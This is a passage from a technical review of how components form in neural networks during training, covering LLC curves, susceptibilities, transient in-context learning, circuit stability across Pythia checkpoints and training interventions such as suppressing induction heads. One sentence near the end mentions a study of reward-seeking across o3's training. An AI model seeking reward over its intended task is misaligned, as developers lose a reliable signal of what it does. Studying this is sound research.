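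At the final checkpoint, the refined LLCs ranked the heads in nearly the same order as ablation that replaced each head's output with its output on other inputs, and the Hessian traces gave a similar order. Someone who only wants to know which heads matter most in a finished model could therefore use ablation, which generally takes less computation. The refined LLC's advantage was that the shapes of its curves over training separated different types of head. But this comparison isn't fully independent, because the researchers used ablation to define the types and judged much of the separation by eye.

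### Susceptibility clusters and autoencoder features

Gordon and colleagues compared their 510 clusters of tokens from Pythia-14M with features from sparse autoencoders for the larger Pythia-70M, because no trained autoencoders were available for the smaller model. Tokens in the same cluster tend to have similar susceptibilities in the larger model too, which gives some reason to make the comparison across models. Still, a cluster could lack a matching feature because the two methods find different components or because the two models differ.

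For each cluster, the researchers took up to 30 examples and ran Pythia-70M on the surrounding 60 tokens. They counted a feature as active if its strength on the chosen token was at least 0.1 and in the top tenth for that stretch of text. A feature matched the cluster if it was active in at least 80 per cent of the examples, and 259 clusters, or 50.8 per cent, had a match. As a control, they tested each matching feature on tokens from 20 other clusters. Almost all of these features were active less than 5 per cent of the time on those tokens.

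One matched cluster contains opening brackets after a function name, as in p(n). Its feature was active on 93.3 per cent of the examples and 4.3 per cent of the control tokens, which came from 20 random clusters. The feature is therefore not active everywhere, but it could still respond to every opening bracket, since few of the control tokens would be opening brackets. Many clusters contain only two or three common tokens, so features that recognise particular tokens could account for many of the matches. A stricter control would be to test the feature on the same token in a different role, such as the brackets before multiple-choice options, which form separate clusters in Pythia-14M.

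Matches were also more likely because each cluster could match any of about 98,000 autoencoder features, 32,768 from each of three layers. At most 259 of those features, or 0.3 per cent, correspond to a cluster. The two methods therefore find some of the same common patterns, but they don't produce the same set of components.

The unmatched half isn't clear evidence against either method. Gordon and colleagues note that an autoencoder usually explains a token with several features, while their clustering puts each token in one group. A token that follows two patterns could have a feature for one and belong to a cluster for the other. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds also learn partly different features, so even a second autoencoder for Pythia-70M would not fully match the first. The match rate between two such autoencoders, measured by the same rule, would be a useful benchmark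 for the 50.8 per cent.

Even a perfect match would show only that both methods had detected the same pattern in the text, not that the same heads or neurons are involved. To test that, researchers could take a matched feature and cluster in a single model, ablate the feature, separately ablate the heads with the strongest susceptibilities for the cluster, and check whether the same predictions get worse.

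## What does the training path show that the final weights do not, and what does it cost?

Ji and colleagues worked out the bracket circuit in Pythia-1B from the finished model, but needed earlier checkpoints to learn that some of its roles had moved between heads. This is typical, because the final weights determine what a component does now, but only the training path shows when it formed, what it did before, and which other structures formed and later disappeared. It is less clear whether this history should change how researchers interpret the finished network.

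### Neurons left over from early training

Neurons that respond mainly to one class of image once seemed an obvious place to look for components. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether image classifiers need them. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is its average activation on its favourite class and r its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. They then trained networks to minimise

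classification loss − α × average selectivity

so that a negative α discourages selective neurons. Ablation can show only whether a trained network relies on such neurons, whereas this experiment tests whether it needs to develop them at all.

In a ResNet18 classifier, setting α to −1 cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. Accuracy fell below its original level only when selectivity dropped to about 0.10. Two other classifiers didn't improve, but both could lose most of their selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in all three. The selectivity might have been spread over combinations of neurons rather than removed, so Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the most selective combinations. These became less selective too.

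*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examines why these neurons develop if networks can do without them. The researchers followed a larger classifier, ResNet-50, through 90 epochs. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers, though not to zero, and stayed high in the last group of layers.

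The researchers next penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different points in training. A strong penalty (α = −20) from the start of training lowered accuracy for as long as it was applied. The same penalty made little difference when introduced after one to five epochs. They suspect that early in training, when the network is close to linear, it uses selective neurons as a crude shortcut.

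This result is consistent with the improvement in ResNet18, because the harmful penalty was 20 times as strong. With α at −1, penalising selectivity from the start made little difference in ResNet-50 either.

The training history explains why these neurons exist, but static analysis had already shown that they were unimportant. In the early and middle layers of the finished ResNet-50, removing the most selective neurons did less damage than removing random ones, so selectivity was a poor guide to importance there. The "remnant" explanation is also incomplete, because the selectivity curves are averages over groups of layers and don't show whether the same neurons were selective in the first epoch and at the end of training. It also doesn't apply to the last group of layers, where selective neurons stayed important throughout.

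### Abilities that appear and then fade

Some structures that form during training leave much less behind in the final weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. A model could label the ninth image by copying the label from a matching image in the sequence, which is in-context learning, or by memorising which label belongs to each character. To tell these strategies apart, they tested the models on sequences with the labels replaced at random by 0 and 1, so that memorised labels were useless.

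Accuracy on this test rose well above chance and later fell back, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same setup stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, so its results showed no decline. A moderate penalty on large weights preserved in-context learning for as long as the researchers trained the models. They used only two random seeds per experiment and did not test language models, so they haven't shown that large language models lose in-context learning in this way.

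The follow-up study *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examined the internals of a smaller model, a two-layer, attention-only transformer trained on sequences with just two labelled images. The final strategy was a hybrid. The model had memorized which label belongs to the character, but could output that label only if it appeared in the sequence, though it could be next to the wrong image.

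The second-layer heads began as induction heads and kept almost the same function under the new strategy. The first-layer heads changed from attending to the previous token to attending to the current token. To confirm this, the researchers combined layers from different checkpoints. When they put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, each checkpoint behaved much as it had before, as long as the induction circuit had already formed. When they instead froze the first layer at one checkpoint, the model's behaviour stopped changing after that checkpoint.

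These experiments need saved checkpoints. They help to explain why the finished network's second-layer heads depend heavily on the first layer, even though a one-layer model can learn the same final strategy. Removing the first layer's contribution to those heads' keys, the vectors that determine where they attend, cut accuracy from 98.7 to 57.5 per cent, where chance is 50. The first layer is probably involved because the final strategy shares second-layer heads with the earlier one. The researchers still worked out the final strategy itself from the final weights.

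Their mathematical model of the change has the loss

L = (|a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c|² + μ) × |d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c|² + α|a⊗d|²

where the starred vectors are the target values and α now sets the strength of competition. The operation ⊗ multiplies every combination of entries, so each strategy works only when all three of its parts are right. In-context learning uses a, b and c, and the final strategy uses d, b and c. The shared vectors b and c stand for the second layer, while a and d are rival uses of the first. The last term penalises having both. Because of the constant μ, only the final strategy can bring the loss to zero, but d has eight times as many entries as a and takes longer to learn. In simulations, a therefore grows first and later shrinks back towards zero.

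*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar detour in transformers that infer a linear rule from examples. Each model trained on a fixed set of rules. It could use ridge regression, a standard method that also works for new rules, or memorise the set and work out which member fits the examples. With few rules, models went straight to memorising. With 16 to 128, they approached ridge regression and then switched to memorising. With 362 or more, they stayed close to ridge regression.

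Carroll and colleagues explain the detour by a trade-off between loss and LLC, in which the general solution is simpler but the memorised one is more accurate. As this explanation predicts, the LLC of the memorising models rose with M and passed that of the general solution at about the value of M where detours began. The theory also predicts that the memorised solution will eventually replace ridge regression for any finite set of rules, but with large sets this never happened. The evidence for the detour comes from the models' outputs, so it doesn't identify any components that formed and disappeared.

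### The same algorithm with different heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence that one late checkpoint can be enough. The team searched for the circuits behind four simple tasks at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a coat to" with "Ann".

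Individual heads gained and lost functions during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4,6 began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. On another task, head 5,9 predicted the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", until late in training. Head 11,0 took on more of this role just as head 5,9 lost it, and the model's performance barely changed.

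To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, the researchers first worked out how the finished model chooses the name. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to steer attention away from it, and a last group raises the score of the right name or lowers that of the wrong one. For each step, they then calculated at earlier checkpoints

share = effect of ablating the heads in that step / effect of ablating everything that could do the same job.

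Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly steady, generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last group. The larger models gave similar results, although they also used a type of head that the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked.

It is therefore reasonable to guess that a finished model's algorithm also appears in earlier checkpoints, in larger models, and in the same model after further training, but not that the same heads carry it out. However, the researchers derived the three steps from the final circuit, so they could have missed a mechanism that existed only earlier in training. They also studied only simple tasks and one model family.

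Even a simple task may not have a single algorithm. In all three models they tested, Rai and colleagues found pairs of variants of the name task for which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. The stability that Tigges and colleagues report may therefore apply only to the sentence patterns they used.

The opposite happened in the handwriting model, where the second-layer heads stayed while the strategy changed. Whether the heads change therefore doesn't establish whether the algorithm does. The handwriting task was designed to have competing solutions, while ordinary text may offer fewer good alternatives for choosing a name. Researchers have checked too few tasks to say which pattern is more common.

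### What changes from one run to another

A training path is also only one of many that the same recipe could have produced. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of each of five Pythia models, changing the initial weights and the order of the data. The main phases of learning came at similar times. For example, accuracy began to improve at around step 1,000 in all sizes. Two of the largest models' runs were outliers, with sudden spikes in their loss.

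The copies' individual answers matched less closely. The researchers measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5, so models can develop on the same schedule and still end up answering differently.

Attention heads also vary between separately trained copies of a model. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small transformer designs. They compared each head in one copy with the head in the same layer of every other copy that had the most similar attention patterns, then averaged the similarities. In one eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Training with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that handles weight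 decay separately, made most designs more consistent and hardly changed their performance.

The residual stream seemed more consistent than the heads, which may explain how copies with different heads produce similar outputs. But Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for the residual stream, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Less consistent heads tended to matter more in later layers, though the correlations were small and noisy.

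*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), the study of ambiguous words that Trott co-wrote, followed nine copies of Pythia-14M, each trained from a different seed, through all 154 checkpoints. According to Biderman and colleagues' summary, the layers that contained the most important heads differed between copies. Wang and colleagues found that the response curves in a smaller model's susceptibility maps had similar overall shapes in all four seeds, and differed most after the curves began to separate. The time at which a model's induction heads form may therefore be similar in a new run even when the time for one particular head isn't. A researcher with only one run can't tell which parts of its history would change with another seed, however many checkpoints were saved.

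### Would the path give better groups?

A direct test would have two analysts divide the same model into components, one using the full training path and the other using only the final weights. Ablations on new inputs would then show whose components better predict which abilities fail together.

Clustering heads by their refined LLC curves shows that the LLC is more informative when tracked over training than when measured only at the end. This comes close to showing that training history reveals components that the best static methods would miss, but the comparison is only with final LLC values, and static analysis had already found the types of head that the curves recovered.

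### Storage and access

Storing a training path takes fairly little disk space. At half precision each parameter takes two bytes, so one copy of a 1-billion-parameter model takes 2 GB. To resume training exactly, developers also need the optimiser states, which are the running averages that Adam keeps for each parameter. Storing two such averages and a more precise copy of the weights, at four bytes each, raises the total from 2 to 14 bytes per parameter.

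| Model size | 154 checkpoints, weights only | With optimiser states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 308 GB | about 2.2 TB |
| 1 trillion parameters | 308 TB | about 2.2 PB |

Even the larger figures are small compared with the cost of training a trillion-parameter model. But Pythia's 154 checkpoints may be too few, because they are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. Lee and colleagues had to train their own copy of a Pythia model to see exactly when induction heads formed. Saving the 1-billion-parameter model every 100 steps of a run as long as Pythia's would take about 2.9 TB for the weights alone. Loss Change Allocation needs the changes in the weights over much shorter intervals than that.

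Analysis adds its own costs. Tigges and colleagues left Pythia's two largest models out of their circuit search because of the computation required, and tested the algorithm at only about a third of the checkpoints in the larger models they did include. Repeating whole runs costs more again, which is why van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters. They list several public collections:

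| Collection | Models | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion parameters | 154 per model |
| PolyPythias | Nine more runs at each of five sizes, up to 410 million | 154 per run |
| GPT-2 replications | Ten runs across two sizes, 124 and 355 million | 600 per run |
| MultiBERTs | 25 runs of BERT, an older kind of text model | 28 during training, for five of the runs |

OLMo and BLOOM also have public checkpoints, which Hakimi, Xu, Bayazit and their colleagues used. Many other open-model developers release only the final weights. Pythia and PolyPythias come with their training data as well, which researchers need to trace components to particular examples.

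Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the weights of their strongest models, so outside researchers can't apply most static methods to them, let alone study how their components formed. Access to intermediate versions depends on the developer's cooperation. For example, Apollo Research and OpenAI collaborated to study reward-seeking at different stages of o3's training.

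## Does changing the data or the training process change components as predicted?

Two changes can coincide in training without one causing the other, as in the competing parity tasks Liu and colleagues studied. Deliberately changing the training is therefore a harder test than observing it. If researchers have found a real component and understand what makes it form, they should be able to predict which changes will advance, delay or replace it, and which abilities will change with it. Chen, Luo and Pan ran such a test by retraining models with either more or less of the high-influence data, which changed when induction heads formed.

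### Suppressing a mechanism during training

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) was an early test on a language model. It studied BERT-base, a 12-layer model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of the model's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, for example by linking verbs to their objects. In ordinary training, this "syntactic attention structure" appeared abruptly, during a steep fall in the loss. Soon afterwards the model improved at grammar, measured by whether it scored sentences like "The boys saw themselves" higher than sentences like "The boys saw himself". But among 25 finished BERT models with different random seeds, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar.

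To test for a causal link, the researchers changed the training loss to

prediction loss + λ Σ γ(x, y)

where the sum covers grammatically linked pairs of words, and γ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head. A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. The table shows averages over three runs. Chance on the grammar test is 50 per cent.

| Syntactic attention | Loss, step 100,000 | Grammar, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | Grammar, step 300,000 |
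|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Promoted | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppressing syntactic attention prevented the sudden improvement in grammar, as predicted. Accuracy stayed above chance, however, so the model could learn some grammar without it. Promoting syntactic attention made it appear earlier but barely helped grammar and made general prediction much worse. Too little syntactic attention does harm but more than the usual amount doesn't help, which may explain why the 25 models showed no correlation.

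The effect also depended on when the penalty was lifted. After 3,000 steps of suppression, the structure formed earlier and more strongly than usual, although the small improvement in loss had disappeared by step 300,000. After much longer suppression, the structure never appeared abruptly. Lifting the penalty at around step 6,000 produced the worst models, because suppressed models were then adopting another strategy that seemed to rely on more distant words. Whenever the structure formed, the improvement in grammar followed, which is much better evidence of a link between them than one coincidence in an ordinary run.

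However, the penalty may have affected more than grammar. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and the suppressed models paid less attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the true cause could be something closely tied to the structure they measured. Penalising attention between equally close but unrelated words would help separate the two explanations.

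*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports that language models' predictions match human reading times best at about the point in training when specialised attention heads form, and less well after that. Suppressing those heads during pretraining reduced the decline, but ablating them gave mixed results.

### Supplying a finished part from the start

Researchers can also do the opposite and give the network a working part at the start of training, to see whether the rest had been waiting for it. In the four-weight model, fixing b at 1 changes the equation for a to

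da/dt = 0.9(1 − a).

The weight a now rises immediately, and the output on type A examples reaches one half at t = 0.65 instead of 2.55. Fixing c at 1 would not affect a. The experiment therefore shows which weights depend on each other during learning.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues did this in a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer (*What needs to go right for an induction head?*, 2024). As in the later study of fading in-context learning, each sequence had two labelled images and a third to label, but here the labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to copy the right one from the context. At first it guessed between the two labels, then its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent as induction heads formed.

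The researchers fixed ("clamped") selected activations at ideal values throughout training and watched how the model learned the rest.

| Supplied from the start | How the model learned the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A plateau, then a jump lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Almost the same |
| The full first-layer step, which marks each token with the one before it | A plateau, then a jump lasting about 75,000 iterations |
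| The first-layer step and the search for the matching image | Smoothly, with no plateau |
| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a jump lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first-layer step and copying | Almost smoothly |

They concluded that the jump comes from three subcircuits forming together: the first-layer step, matching, and copying. Each forms fairly smoothly when the other two already work. Earlier accounts had mostly treated copying as easy and focused on matching.

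This division also explained the effects of changing the data. Using more kinds of image delayed only matching, and using more labels delayed only copying. When the researchers supplied only the first-layer step, both changes delayed learning, so studying the induction head as one unit would have hidden the difference. But Singh and colleagues offered this explanation after seeing the delays and did not predict their size.

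Checkpoints of an ordinary run did not reveal the same division. The researchers replaced one part of each checkpoint with its ideal version and measured the loss. Both measures they tried showed a jump, including the one for copying, even though copying is learned smoothly when the matching part works from the start. In an ordinary run, unfinished parts delay each other's learning, so a part's curve doesn't show how it would learn if the others already worked.

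Fixing the first layer's weights at their final trained values worked far better when those values came from a run with the same random seed as the second layer. With weights from other seeds, the second layer had to learn where in the residual stream to find the information, so the researchers clamped activations instead. But their ideal first-layer step supplied its information in a cleaner form than a real first layer would, so the measured learning times are probably too short. The model was also tiny, with vectors of 64 numbers, and took about seven minutes to train on a laptop. Clamping a part of a large language model would require knowing what that part should ideally do on every input.

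### Choosing data from susceptibilities

The clamping experiments change the network directly. In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet change only the data, and they calculate the change from susceptibilities, the responses of a model's components to small shifts in the data. Let μ be a list of measurements, such as one for each head, and let h be the weights given to different kinds of data. For small changes,

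dμ = χ dh

where χ is the table of susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet invert this relationship:

dh = χ⁺ dμ_target.

The pseudoinverse χ⁺ gives the smallest change in the data that comes as close as possible to the desired change in the model. The calculation is easier to follow after singular value decomposition, which writes the table as

χ = Σ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ.

Each term pairs a pattern across the components, uₖ, with a pattern across the data, vₖ. To change the components along uₖ, the researcher reweights the data along vₖ in proportion to 1/σₖ, so a weaker connection (smaller σₖ) requires a larger change in the data.

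Changing the data mixture cannot reach every target. In the four-weight model, a larger share of type A data constrains a more tightly and c less tightly, and a larger share of type B data does the reverse. Since increasing one type's share reduces the other's, no mixture can constrain both a and c more tightly.

For their first experiment, Wang and Murfet used the 3-million-parameter, two-layer transformer from the earlier susceptibility studies. The second principal component of its susceptibilities pairs the induction circuit with tokens that complete repeated sequences. They multiplied the loss on the tokens most strongly associated with the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each multiplier.

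With a weight of 0, induction heads almost completely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and scored higher on the standard test of induction. Ordinary models typically had one induction head, sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. These results match the prediction. But a weight of 0 also changed the heads' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets, and every reweighted model predicted the original data less well than the ordinary one.

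Measuring enough susceptibilities for the intervention also took about 500 times as much computation as training the model, which is a lot for what it achieved. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*) suppressed induction in models with 1 billion parameters using a simple rule called Hapax, which ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair already seen in the context. After 5,000 steps, ordinary models could continue repeated random sequences 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 13.3 per cent under Hapax. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random left accuracy at 93.5 per cent, so the choice of tokens caused the drop. For a mechanism as well understood as induction, researchers don't need susceptibilities to find the relevant data.

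Wang and Murfet also tried to create a new pattern of responses. They replaced half of the closing curly brackets in the training data with runs of up to 50 brackets, expecting the model's responses to arrange these runs by length. The responses already arranged runs of spaces this way, in a pattern called a "fin". The new fin appeared in the map of susceptibilities. Replacing runs of spaces with single spaces broke up the original fin. Wang and Murfet chose these changes by looking at the maps, without using the equation.

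### Choosing between two solutions

A more demanding experiment trained small transformers with two or three layers to decide whether a sequence of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a model could answer every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting each type of bracket. Testing a model on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, because only a model that counts would accept them.

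Because a Bayesian learner favours the solution with the lower LLC when losses are equal, Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than that of the other. Under simplifying assumptions, the equation says to favour nesting by weighting each example in proportion to

χ(counting) − χ(nesting)

where each χ is the example's effect on the LLC of that solution. They measured these effects for 1,024 training examples and compared the three models that most clearly checked nesting with the three that most clearly counted. Two types of example stood out:

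- "almost nested" sequences, which would be correct without two extra closing brackets at the end, and which should favour counting;
- "almost equal" sequences, whose numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two and which mostly have more closing than opening brackets at any point, and which should favour nesting.

They generated about 18,000 to 19,000 sequences of each type, replaced some of the 200,000 training examples with several copies of these sequences, and trained 100 new models on each dataset.

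| Training data | Predicted change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Average accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" | Rises for nesting | Rises for nesting, barely changes for counting | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" | Rises for counting | Falls for both, most for nesting | 49.7% |

Both datasets moved the models in the intended direction, and all 100 models trained on extra "almost nested" sequences learned to count. But the prediction about the LLC failed for "almost equal" sequences, which were supposed to make counting more complex and instead made nesting simpler. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a calculation that assumes small changes.

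There is also a simpler explanation that doesn't involve the LLC. "Almost equal" sequences start with a closing bracket, so a model that checks nesting can reject them immediately, while a model that counts has to detect a difference of only two. "Almost nested" sequences look correct until the end, which removes this shortcut. The susceptibilities identified useful examples that few people would have thought to add, but the retraining doesn't establish that the LLC determined which rule the model learned.

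In both experiments, Wang and Murfet changed the data once, before training. They haven't tried adjusting it as components form, which they consider the method's most promising use. Timing could matter a great deal, as it did when Lee and colleagues gave induction tokens extra weight. Wang and Murfet also haven't tested whether the calculation can steer components in large models.

### Control without the right unit

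A successful intervention shows that a measurement gives researchers some control over training, but not that they have divided the network correctly. In the four-weight model, leaving out type B examples stops the second pair from forming. That prediction succeeds whether an analyst thinks the component is c alone, c and d together, or whatever handles type B. Holding c at zero while d trains is more informative, because the output on type B then stays at zero, which rules out d alone as the component. Similarly, the bracket experiment changed which rule the models learned, but it measured the LLC of whole models, so it didn't locate either rule in particular weights.

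Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for in-context learning in general. If so, suppressing them should harm even tasks where the answer isn't in the context, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing two other countries paired with theirs. Şahin and colleagues tested this on 34 such tasks. Hapax, their model with suppressed induction heads, had only one head of 128 with a strong induction pattern, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Yet its average accuracy was 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model. When they removed examples that had the same answer as the question, so that copying couldn't help, Hapax scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1 per cent.

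The older measure of in-context learning, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, however, jumped in the ordinary model and got worse under Hapax. On tokens that copying couldn't predict, the measure no longer jumped in the ordinary model, and the two models scored about the same. The sudden change therefore seems to reflect copying, not in-context learning as a whole. The main comparison used one seed, although two further seeds and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models gave similar results. Hapax also weakened copying without eliminating it, so the remaining induction heads may still contribute.

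Making a component stronger doesn't guarantee that the model will use it more. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short repeated sequences of random tokens into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, keeping total compute the same. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but the models were not consistently better at learning from examples. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had stronger induction heads and did better on simple in-context tasks. Sabry and Belz also tried reversed sequences to produce heads that copy backwards, but almost none formed at any size.

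Sabry and Belz also ablated the strongest induction heads and found that models trained only on natural text usually lost the most accuracy. They conclude that these models depend more on their induction heads, but their controls make this less certain. At 0.5 billion parameters, the ablation lowered the natural-text model's score by 14.6 per cent and that of the model trained with forward copies by 10.3 per cent. Ablating random heads lowered the natural-text model's score by 4.2 per cent but raised the other model's by 3.8 per cent. Relative to random ablation, the model trained with copies depended slightly more on its induction heads.

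Copying may involve more than one kind of component. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports heads that copy whole words or concepts, alongside heads that copy single tokens. Ablating the token-level heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. The concept-level heads mattered for tasks such as translating words, and they still developed under Hapax. A researcher who tracked only token-level heads would have correctly predicted that Hapax weakens copying, but would have missed heads that some of the surviving abilities probably depend on.
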